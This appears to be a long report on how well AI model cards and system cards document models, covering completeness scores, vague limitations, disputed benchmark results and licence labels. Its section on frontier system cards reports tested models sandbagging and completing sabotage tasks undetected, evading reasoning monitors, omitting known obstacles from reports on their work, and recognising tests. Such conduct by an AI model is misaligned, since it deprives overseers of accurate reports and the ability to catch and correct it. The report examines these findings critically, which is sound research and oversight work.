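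Suppose someone uploads a language model called Plover, picks a licence from a menu and writes nothing. The example is invented and its field counts are approximate, but the counts fit the published results.

| Category | Fields present | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 4 of 4 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 2 of 5 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Basic information | 6 of 7 | 20 | 17.1 |
| Model card | 2 of 16 | 30 | 3.8 |
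| External references | 2 of 4 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Subtotal | | | 53.9 |
| After the 5% deduction | | | 51.2 |

Plover's required fields, which the generator always writes, hold details of the inventory file itself, such as its format and serial number. The two metadata fields are the uploader's name and a purpose that the software can infer. Basic information includes the model's name and version, the licence and a placeholder description. The two model-card fields are technical settings from configuration files: the model's vocabulary size and the type of tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model. The two links lead to Plover's own page and its files.

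Plover scores 51.2, about three points below the real average of 54.31, although its owner supplied only the licence. If the owner added careful sections on limitations and safety risks, and the software recognised both, the score would rise to 54.8. Each section would add 1.8 points, less than the 2.7 points for the licence tag.

The real scores have a similar floor. All 97,940 models scored between 46.6 and 68.7, and half were between 50.9 and 58.1. The lowest score equals the combined worst results from each category, 49.1, after a 5% deduction. The average is less than eight points above the lowest score. Erfan and colleagues call the inventories "moderately complete", but more than 40 of the points come from fields that hardly vary between models.

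The weights also reflect the needs of a security inventory, which differ from those of a reader deciding whether to trust a model. *Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools* (2025), a note by hsiangjenli, reproduces part of the field list from an earlier version of the generator. In that version, the name of the inventory's file format was a critical field worth four points, while information on how well people can understand the model's outputs was a supplementary field worth one.

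The average for the model-card category alone was 19.51%. This is a better guide than the total, though it too includes some configuration settings. The table gives the share of inventories in which Erfan and colleagues found selected fields from all the categories.

| Field | Share of inventories |
|---|---|
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Type of tokenizer | 61.65% |
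| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description that is more than a placeholder | 0.22% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |

### Where the empty descriptions come from

The first and ninth rows of the table cover the same field in the same inventories. The field is rarely empty, but nearly all the entries are placeholders. The scoring formula only checks whether the field is filled in, so a placeholder earns as much as a real description. If placeholders earned no credit, the average score would fall by about 2.7 points.

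Many of the placeholders may belong to models whose cards describe them well, so the figure of 211 does not show how many of these models have a proper description on Hugging Face. According to hsiangjenli, the generator searched tags, configuration files and the text of the card, and inserted a fallback value when it found nothing, so that the inventory kept its structure. The instructions in OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* list summarising a model's description as an optional setting. Erfan and colleagues describe giving the generator a model's name and a place to save the result, but do not mention turning this setting on.

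A fallback value can also be false. In *Improve CycloneDX AIBOM Output Quality and Ensure Model Component Type*, ptomanRH quotes code from a different generator that inserts "No description available" when a model has no description and "text-to-speech" when it has no stated purpose. A translation model with a missing tag would therefore be listed in its inventory as a program that reads text aloud. A blank would be more useful, because the reader would know to look elsewhere.

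People also leave placeholders, such as the "More Information Needed" in Hugging Face's template, and copy boilerplate from one card to the next. This may explain an odd result in the inventories. Among models with a dataset and a research paper, 83.62% of those without a licence had text on technical limitations, compared with 37.02% of those with a licence. People who forgot the licence are unlikely to have been more than twice as careful about limitations. More likely, many of the 2,216 models without a licence came from a few uploaders or tools that put the same text on every card, but Erfan and colleagues did not compare the wording.

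### Checking the zeros against real cards

Seven model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations, performance metrics and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 inventories. Neglect alone is very unlikely to explain this, because authors vary in what they fill in, and Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found text on intended use in about a fifth of the cards they read. The zero count suggests that the generator cannot find the information or does not copy it into the right field.

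Three well-known cards support this explanation. Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)* covers an early Google language model that still gets about three million downloads a month. Hugging Face staff wrote the card because the team that released BERT had not. Under "Intended uses & limitations", the card recommends training the model further for tasks such as classifying sentences or answering questions. For generating text, it suggests other models. It also has sections on training and test results, two more topics for which the inventories show zero.

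The card for Microsoft's Phi-4 (Hugging Face, *phi 4*, 2024) has an "Intended Use" table that lists primary and out-of-scope uses separately. Erfan and colleagues name Phi-4 among the model families with the highest-scoring inventories, so the generator must have processed at least some versions of it.

The card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* also has an "Intended Use" section, and it rules out use in languages other than the eight it lists as supported. This card is weaker evidence because Meta requires users to share their contact details before opening the files, which may have blocked the generator. The card also estimates that training the model released 420 tonnes of greenhouse gases, and the inventories contain almost no environmental information of this kind.

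Three cards are too few to estimate how often the generator misses something, and some of the sections counted as missing are in fact absent. In *Update README.md*, for example, calcuis deleted the "Intended Use" section from the card of a re-uploaded copy of Phi-4 but kept the release date and licence. Such copies are common on Hugging Face and are often compressed to run on ordinary computers. Many of the 269 models that shared the top score of 68.7 were redistributed or compressed versions of well-known models.

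Erfan and colleagues checked a sample of 100 inventories by hand, but they compared them with the generator's score reports. This could reveal scores that had been copied wrongly, but not sections of the card that the generator had missed. They acknowledge that the generator's limitations may affect which fields appear, but still treat intended use and ethical considerations as gaps in the documentation and advise model makers to write more. Writing more about intended use would help readers, but probably wouldn't raise the card's score.

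The figures for limitations (16.74%) and safety-risk assessments (9.76%) are more believable because they vary from model to model. They could still be too low if the generator misses real sections, or too high if it counts boilerplate. The limitations figure is close to the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found with keywords in 2022, but this is weak support because the samples differ and both methods can miss text under unusual headings.

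Comparisons between groups of models are safer, because the same software processed all of them. Among models with both a research paper and a named dataset, 49.04% had text on limitations, compared with 7.16% of models with neither. Research teams may use headings that the generator recognises more easily, which could explain part of this gap but probably not a sevenfold difference.

OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) treats the generator as unfinished and lists better field checks, completeness scoring and automatic extraction as goals of the project. An earlier generator from D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with a sample of 312 models because the cards were incomplete and had no standard layout.

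### What a better measure would check

A completeness score is useful for finding gaps. If a card has no text on limitations, readers won't learn about them there, and a company with thousands of models can use the scores to decide which cards to fix first. A high score is much less informative, because the fields may contain placeholders, boilerplate or details generated automatically by software.

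The simplest improvement is to count placeholders as blanks. Erfan and colleagues recommend that generators separate the presence of text from its quality and also check, for example, whether licences are consistent and datasets traceable. A measure should also come with an error rate. Researchers could read a few hundred random cards, record what each covers and publish how often the software missed a section or counted an empty one as filled in. Reading even 20 cards would probably have exposed the problem with intended use.

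Scores should also give credit for answers such as "not applicable" or "confidential", because otherwise authors have a reason to write something vague instead.

It is harder to measure whether the text is specific. One test is whether a passage would still be true on another model's card. Meta's card describes the training data of Llama 3.1 as "a new mix of publicly available online data", which would be true of many language models. BERT's card names its two sources, English Wikipedia and a collection of 11,038 unpublished books. A review that checks only whether the field is filled in would score both cards the same on training data. Meta's card gives precise emissions figures, so its vagueness about training data does not come from a general lack of care.

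BERT's card is also specific about bias. It shows that when the model completes the sentence "The man worked as a", its top five suggestions are lawyer, waiter, cop, detective and doctor. For "The woman worked as a", they are nurse, waitress, maid, housekeeper and cook. A developer building a recruitment tool can see what might go wrong and repeat the test in a minute.

Software could do some of this work by flagging passages that recur word for word on thousands of cards. It would need exceptions for licence terms and for copies of a model, which should keep the original warnings. The check will matter more as language models draft more cards. *AdaQE-CG*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that fills missing fields with material from the cards of similar models. This makes a card more complete, but the added text may not be true of the model it describes.

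Researchers could also give readers a card and a decision to make, then check whether they reach the right answer. Meta's card for Llama 3.1 lists Portuguese as a supported language but not Swedish, so a clinic in Stockholm could quickly rule out using the model as it stands. The card would be less help to a publisher who wanted to know whether its books were in the training data. A score based on such questions would depend on who is asking, which would make cards harder to rank but would be closer to how people choose models.

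A document can follow a template closely and still not be useful. *phi 4*, a review by the Dublin research lab AIAL, gave Microsoft's training-data document two grades, a D and an F, although the document's structure closely matched the European Union's template.

None of these checks would show whether a specific statement is correct. For example, BERT's card reports an average score of 79.6 on GLUE, a set of language tests, and the only way to confirm it is to rerun the tests.

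## Do model cards admit weaknesses and report results accurately?

Few model cards describe weaknesses in a way readers can act on, and outsiders have checked very few of the reported results. Some repeat tests came close to the published score, while others differed by more than 15 points, largely because outsiders and developers ran the test differently. None of these checks covered a random sample of cards, so the share of cards with false results is unknown.

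### What limitations sections contain

Liang and colleagues used software to group similar sentences from the limitations sections of Hugging Face cards, then named the groups themselves. They found three main themes, and a section can contain more than one.

| Theme | All limitations sections | Sections in the top 100 cards | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the data | 30.1% | 51.4% | The training text was mostly biomedical, so the model may do worse in other fields |
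| Limits of the model | 27.2% | 54.0% | The model may leave the end of a long text out of its summary |
| Disclaimers | 11.6% | 89.2% | Whoever deploys the model is responsible for reducing its risks |

Only 17.4% of all cards had such a section, so about 5% of all cards described a limit of the data and about 5% a limit of the model. The three shares in the first column add up to 69%, so at least 31% of the sections fit none of the themes. Some of those sections may be better than the table suggests, because grouping software tends to leave out sentences that are unlike the rest, and a description of a weakness specific to one model would be such a sentence.

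Popular cards do admit weaknesses more often. The paper's text describes the shares of top 100 cards that mention data and model limits as similar to those for all cards, but its table shows they are nearly twice as high. The gap is much larger for disclaimers, where the top 100 share is almost eight times the overall share.

Disclaimers and limitations can look alike, but they are useful to different people. One card warns that a summarising model may ignore text after the first 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a law firm knows it must split a long contract before summarising it. Another card states that third parties who deploy the model have a "responsibility to mitigate the risks arising from their use". This may protect the developer, but the firm learns nothing about what could go wrong. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. Liang and colleagues also counted as a disclaimer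 the statement that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool", although a hospital could act on it.

### Warnings without detail

*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at how specific such warnings are. The researchers collected model documents from GitHub and from the 2,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, used keywords to find those that discussed ethics, and removed near-copies. They then read 265 documents, 186 of them Hugging Face cards.

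This sample should have been favourable, since the models were mostly popular and every author had raised ethics in some way. Even so, of the documents that discussed risks in a model's behaviour, 75.3% mentioned them only briefly, 18.5% gave an example and 6.2% gave a measured result. One of the better cards, for a program that detects toxic comments, has a table of the program's performance on comments about different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. Far more often, authors wrote that the output might be biased. In about 38% of the mentions of bias, they did not say which group the model might treat unfairly.

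Only 28.3% of the documents advised developers who build on the model how to reduce the risks, and Gao and colleagues judged about a third of that advice to be actionable. The card for a model called StableBeluga tells developers to perform safety testing before they deploy it but doesn't suggest a test. Salesforce's card for its CTRL model recommends a measure that engineers can implement, which is to screen the text that goes in and comes out.

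Some of the text was boilerplate that was not about the model. Twenty-one documents contained the same stock sentence about how much research exists on bias in language models, and 21 Hugging Face cards had a placeholder such as "More information needed" under an ethics heading. Gao and colleagues removed near-copies before reading, so boilerplate is probably more common on Hugging Face than in their sample. They did not test any of the models, so they could judge whether a warning was vague but not whether it was correct.

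In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with AI ethics guidelines. They drew up a list of 43 requirements from 26 guidelines and three documentation templates, then read ten cards. They picked five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised and took the other five from Hugging Face's list of trending models in early 2025.

The five praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards together covered 11. All ten had information on the quality of the training and test results. None explained how a user could understand the model's decisions or described a trade-off between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness. Only one reported an audit. Puhlfürß and colleagues concluded that developers emphasise capabilities to compare well with competitors, acknowledge risks superficially, and may see the card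 as a marketing tool.

That reading is plausible, but it is based on what was missing from ten cards, and the researchers did not ask any developers. Several of the requirements also make little sense for a downloadable model. For example, how a person can override its predictions depends on the product someone builds around it. All ten cards linked to further documentation, which may contain some of the missing information.

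A third study considered what companies need to know before they build on someone else's model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded general-purpose models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 376 had some text on safety. The paper criticises two omissions in particular:

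- Safety sections often warn that the model may generate harmful content, but leave out how the developer tested it, which failures occurred, and what makes the safeguards give way. A company cannot repeat such a test or prepare for the failures.
- Many developers train their models partly on the output of other models, and few disclose this in any standard way. A company therefore cannot tell whether a model's habit of refusing certain requests, or a fault in its answers, came from another developer's system.

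To support their argument, Chae and colleagues searched the documentation of 500 models for safety keywords. They found terms related to information security for 288 models and to harmful bias for 183, but a keyword can appear in an empty warning as easily as in a test report. They did not count how many safety sections consisted only of disclaimers, so the 75.3% from Gao and colleagues is still the closest available measure. Downloads did not predict the number of keywords, although popular models generally have fuller cards. The developer mattered more, as Meta and Google used many of the terms while the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

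### Do the stated results hold up?

Engineers who reuse models often complain that model cards do not admit weaknesses or report results accurately. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), nine of the 12 engineers interviewed said that a model's accuracy or speed often differed from its makers' claims. Two had sometimes failed to get the stated results even when they followed the published steps with the same data and hardware. The study also found cards that refer readers to a research paper for test results, with no assurance that the uploaded model is the one in the paper.

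These are recollections from a dozen people, who probably remember the failures best. A model can also perform worse than expected on a company's own data even if every figure on its card is correct.

*Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin et al., 2022) compared 36 image-recognition models that several online collections offered under the same names. The stated accuracy differed by about one percentage point or more for 12 of the 35 models with comparable figures. The largest gap was 2.62 points, or about 1,300 of the 50,000 test images. The gaps show that two models with the same name may be different models. One collection, for example, had mislabelled version 1.1 of a model called SqueezeNet as version 1.0. The paper took the accuracy figures at face value, so the gaps are not evidence that anyone exaggerated.

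Larger gaps arise when two organisations test the same model in different ways. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists many such cases. In one, Meta's card for a version of Llama 3.1 and a public leaderboard differ by about 18.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Meta had the model write out its reasoning before answering, while the leaderboard used a different method. Both scores can be correct, but anyone who compares Meta's figure with a rival's leaderboard score is comparing test methods as well as models.

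There is also evidence that cards report results accurately. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) measured several Llama models' performance for its own purposes and compared the scores with those on the official cards. The scores matched closely, despite differences in how the tests were run. This is reassuring about a large company whose results many people will check, but it is little evidence about a model that one person uploaded and nobody else has tested.

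Most published results have no score from a second party to check them against. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test. Where several parties had reported scores, these differed by more than a 5% threshold in 7.2% of combinations. In a narrower set of 181 comparisons between organisations using the same measure, scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 (51.9%). The two percentages count different things, and some of the differences could be due to chance, so neither is a rate of false claims.

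When scores do disagree, readers can seldom find out why. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 combinations for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun a test, such as how much randomness is allowed in the model's answers, and the developers' records contained none. Some of the missing settings may appear in reports outside the collection, but they were not with the scores.

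### When the test questions are in the training data

A score can be accurate and still overstate what a model can do. If the test questions were in its training data, the model may be repeating memorized answers. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked 30 language models and found public information about this overlap for nine. Developers had released the training data for four of these and published overlap statistics for the other five. Outsiders could not measure the overlap for the remaining models because they did not have the training data. Test results are therefore also in doubt when a model card is vague about training data.

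*Made in Hungary* (2026), a critical review of Hungarian language models, shows how such problems can mislead readers even when developers disclose them. The developers of one model, CHATPULI, reported adding 7,344 prompts from a set of Hungarian language tests to its training data, and said this partly explained its improved scores. The developers of another, RACKA, used the public practice portion of the same tests instead of the hidden portion used for the official leaderboard, and mentioned this only in the caption of a results table. A reader who took only the scores from their documentation would rank the models wrongly.

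### Licences and parent models

Licence labels are easier to check than reported scores because nobody has to run the model. Many models on Hugging Face are labelled with a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows almost any reuse on condition that the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models with such a label and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications it checked. Most of the models' developers probably intended to allow reuse, but a user who has only the label may not be able to prove permission.

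*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application, and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. One widely used model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache 2.0 label and is part of 1,656 applications. Its card lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no licence and three have licences that require anything derived from them to keep the same terms.

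It is legally unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, so a mismatch is a risk to the user but does not prove that the label is false. A few heavily used datasets account for most of the problem chains. Jewitt and colleagues could trace only models whose authors had tagged their training data, which is 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, so this kind of check misses any model whose author leaves the tag blank.

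Hugging Face also does not verify the field that names a model's parent, the earlier model from which it was adapted, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting such relationships. The paper cites an earlier study that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. Some of those models have no parent to declare because they were the first in their family.

Statistical tests can now expose some errors in what a card says about a model's origins. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that looks for traces of the order in which a model saw its training text. The researchers applied it to a model whose name indicates that it was trained on a collection with the duplicates removed. They found no significant match with that collection but an overwhelming match with the original, so the label on Hugging Face is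 probably wrong. If so, anyone who used this model to study the effect of removing duplicates drew conclusions from the wrong data.

### How a card can mislead without a false statement

Selective emphasis is harder to detect than a wrong label because every sentence on the card may be true. Authors can emphasize selectively through choices they have to make anyway, such as which tests to report and how to average the results.

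*Rollout Cards* found that Meta's card for Llama 3.1 70B and Meta's separate notes on its tests used different kinds of average. That choice can change the reported score. For example, if a model answers 810 of 900 algebra questions and 50 of 100 geometry questions correctly, it scores 86% when all the questions are counted together and 70% when the two subjects' scores are averaged. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that the model got half the geometry questions wrong.

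The same test name can also refer to different versions of a test or sets of results. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to one version, MATH-500, and a particular set of results. Some tests provide no useful information about any model. *Made in Hungary* describes an "integrity" task on which every model in an evaluation scored exactly 27.5, so a developer could truthfully report that its model equalled all its rivals on that task.

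Liang and colleagues found that evaluation sections tend to give scores for a whole test set rather than breakdowns by group. This omission is harder to notice than an empty limitations section, because an evaluation section with three good scores looks finished. Medicine offers a partial remedy, since the US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to report trial results by sex, race and age instead of only the average.

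### Concealment or ignorance?

Authors can only report weaknesses they know about. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* notes that some never measure how well their model performs on unusual input, and that the sites hosting the models offer no automatic way to do so. In Gao and colleagues' sample, some authors said that they had not followed up on the risks, or that they had left the ethical questions for future work. Ignorance probably explains a missing limitations section when the author is a hobbyist, but it is a less convincing explanation for a large company with a testing team.

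Software that drafts model cards can restate weaknesses that someone has written down, but it can't discover from a configuration file that a model works poorly for older patients. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 well-documented models from their files and research papers. Just over half of the cards (54%) were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. But sections that called for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, resembled the human versions less closely. The research papers contributed most to the quality of the drafts, and many models on Hugging Face have no paper.

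There is a little direct evidence that some authors withhold results, though it is one engineer's account of other people's motives. The engineer, interviewed for the 2023 study, said that some authors publish only the training script and keep back the finished model and its scores because the results are sensitive.

Better evidence would come from records of what developers knew when they wrote the card. If a developer's research paper or test logs describe a failure that the card omits, the developer knew about it, though it may have left it out for lack of space. A card's edit history could show that someone wrote a limitation and later deleted it. Researchers could also rerun tests a developer reported for its previous model but dropped for the new one. If the new model usually did worse on the dropped tests than on those the developer kept, selective reporting would be the obvious explanation.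 Tests the developer never ran on any model are less useful here, because a poor result may only mean that the model was built for something else.

Developers could make missing results easy to spot by publishing a list of planned tests before running them, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to such a plan in their records of 635 tests, and it was empty in every one.

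## How well do the leading AI companies document their own models?

The leading AI companies write at length about their safety tests but say very little about their training data. Their system cards include some embarrassing results, but readers can rarely check the tests or compare them with another company's.

### What a system card contains

System cards are now far longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, an average of about 21,600 each. The documents they class as system cards averaged about 30,700. Anthropic's were the longest on average. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these documents, gives the length of Anthropic's June 2026 card as 319 pages. OpenAI's longest card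 in the collection, for its GPT-6 Astra model, has about 28,000 words according to Free Systems, the newsletter behind the count, and would take about two hours to read.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it released the model. The card opens with seven points about safety, then covers training, OpenAI's own use of the model, harmful requests, hostile prompts, health questions and false statements. According to its contents list, about 50 of the first 71 pages are on alignment (whether the model acts as its developers and users intend) and monitorability (how easily people or software can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers). The card then assesses dangerous abilities under the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets thresholds for extra safeguards.

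OpenAI had changed the order by November 17, when it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new card covers dangerous abilities near the front, divided into biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and covers alignment later. Someone comparing the two cards has to find each topic again, although OpenAI wrote both within eleven weeks.

Anthropic's latest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, launched on November 9. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists sections on training, dangerous abilities, cyberattacks, safeguards, the safety of agents and alignment. Anthropic also assesses model welfare, meaning whether the model has interests that deserve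 moral concern.

Google still calls its documents model cards. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for Gemini 3 alongside four others from 2025 and found that each company emphasised different things.

| Model | Prominent topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Refusals, resistance to hostile prompts, abilities with both harmless and harmful uses |
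| Llama 4 (Meta) | Environmental footprint, compressed versions, fine-tuning, safeguards |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Attacks by outside testers, biological and cyber risks, deception, flattery of users |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Risks from agents, alignment, studies of the model's inner workings, welfare |

These emphases partly reflect what each company sells. Compressed versions matter to people who download Llama and run it themselves, but hardly at all to someone who uses ChatGPT through a website. Still, a buyer who cares about energy use or child safety can't assume all five companies covered that topic.

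### A sentence about training data

OpenAI's system cards have grown longer, but their descriptions of training data have become vaguer. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information. Nine months earlier, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) named three kinds of source: public material from the internet, material from business partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers.

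Anthropic discloses little more. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI on the June 2026 models, lists their size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found no meaningful changes from earlier cards in the training section of the Fable 5.2 card.

Companies differ in how much they disclose about training data. Mamirov and colleagues call Gemini 3's section on it detailed, while OpenAI and Anthropic leave some of this information out of their cards. The European Union now requires a separate public summary of training content, which may give readers some of what those cards omit.

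### Embarrassing results

The best argument for the companies is that they publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI has relied on reading its models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and one of the seven points at the front of the Astra card is that this has become harder. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for the general public published on launch day, contains the same admission.

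The GPT-6.2 card continues in this vein. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists several ways in which the new models did worse:

- Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
- Their resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, had declined. OpenAI responded by adjusting what they refuse.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.
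- It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests.

A developer who plans to leave GPT-6.2 Astra working overnight can act on the first of these by checking the finished work instead of relying on the model's report of it. Few limitations sections in Hugging Face model cards are as useful.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific tasks. Anthropic reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only loosely relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. In the biological part of the exercise, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A scientist considering buying the service would see this as a weakness, but it also supports Anthropic's decision to release the model, because a model that plans biological research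 poorly is less useful to a terrorist. Reporting a bad result on a test of dangerous abilities can therefore serve the company's interest.

Both companies also correct their cards in public. Two days after publication, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a change log that listed charts with the wrong model's name and a test whose setting the card had misstated. OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the test. It also rewrote parts of the card's alignment section six days after launch. The new text explains which tests OpenAI built after training and warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere. People who read the card on launch day did not have that warning, which is important for interpreting the whole section.

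### What readers have to take on trust

Readers can reasonably believe OpenAI's finding that its monitoring had become less dependable without repeating the test, because the company had little reason to invent an unflattering result. Favourable results need more support. OpenAI also states that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Outsiders cannot rerun the tasks, which came from inside OpenAI, or check whether the flagging system missed more of the misbehaviour of a model that is better at hiding it.

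Companies bring in outside testers. The Astra card has sections on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a safety lab. Those sections take up about four of the roughly 50 pages on alignment and monitorability. The card also covers tests of prompt injection with the security company Gray Swan. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Anthropic's latest card also includes tests by the institute, along with a report on the model's capabilities by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI.

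These sections are useful, but the company still controls the document in which they appear. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information rarely gives the exact test conditions, shows whether the conclusions hold in other situations, or reveals whether somebody softened or withheld negative findings. When companies do give outsiders access to private information, the contracts are usually confidential, and the company can influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. Readers therefore cannot tell how long the testers had, or what they asked for and did not get, unless the company discloses it in the card.

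Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits with four levels of assurance, and say that current practice reaches the lowest at best. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors at that level would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as well as the model. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo, and might gain from a market in audits. Their criticism of current practice is still fair, since investors would not accept accounts that only the company had examined.

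*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, also found "systemic opacity in key areas", including how companies acquire data and test models before release. It recommended legal protection for outside researchers who evaluate models.

Outside testers can't settle every question either. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has warned of this in its own model cards. Even a test that anyone could repeat might then give the same misleading result each time.

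### When is a result bad enough?

System cards contain verdicts as well as scores, such as that a model has reached the "High" threshold for biological weapons, which commits the company to stronger safeguards. Readers need to know what result would have changed the verdict, but often they don't. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic never made clear what score on its biological tests would have triggered the next threshold. He also disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making such research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Mowshowitz thinks that most of these decisions turn out well, but that they ultimately depend on the company's impressions.

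The companies set the thresholds in separate policies, which they revise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these policies with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. The accounts did not fully identify 64% of the material changes, and omitted 30% altogether. They more often failed to fully identify changes that weakened or removed a commitment (70%) than changes that strengthened one (52%). The figures depend on judgements about what counts as a material change. An AI system made the first round of judgements, and Zhu was the only human to make any. Anthropic has also published marked-up copies that show every edit in recent revisions to its main policy.

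If a company rates two successive models' risk as "low", anyone comparing their cards has to check whether "low" means the same thing in both.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Campsie and colleagues set out to compare the leading models and found that the companies often ran different tests. Even when two companies reported the same test, they might have used different versions, selections of questions, tools or amounts of reasoning. Such differences can change a score considerably, as shown by the 18.5-point gap between Meta's score and the one on a public leaderboard.

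The Astra card shows how much a safety score can depend on the design of the test. OpenAI built its main set of harmful requests from difficult conversations in which its existing models had not responded well. It tested the model without the filters used in the finished product, but in tests involving users under 18 it left the protections for that age group on. If a rival reported 98% on its own set of harmful requests and OpenAI reported 90%, readers couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the rival had a safer model, used easier requests or left its filters on.

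Comparisons between one company's models are more informative, but they also have problems. OpenAI measured resistance to jailbreaks with prompts that attacking programs had written specifically to defeat GPT models. The older models therefore did badly, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Astra's lead over them probably exaggerates the difference a user would notice. To test whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI sensibly took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training. It also warns that policies, test sets and grading methods change, so readers should not generally compare its latest scores with those in earlier cards.

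OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had almost perfect scores on them. On the newer test, the rate at which its models resisted attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 38 to about 2 in 1,000. That is a large improvement for anyone whose agent often reads untrusted web pages. But it leaves the next model almost no room to improve, so OpenAI will need a harder test, and scores on that test will not be comparable with the earlier ones.

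A common template would solve part of this. Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 fields for every important model, including the exact names of its main tests, in a format that software can read. Readers could then see which companies had skipped a topic, but scores would remain hard to compare unless the companies also agreed on test settings or let the same outside group run the same tests on all their models.

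Campsie and colleagues tried to make comparison easier by condensing the documents into Pokémon-style trading cards. The collection on the Free Systems website covers 28 models from nine companies. The cards are quick to read, but their figures still come from tests that differ between companies.

### Two scorecards with different answers

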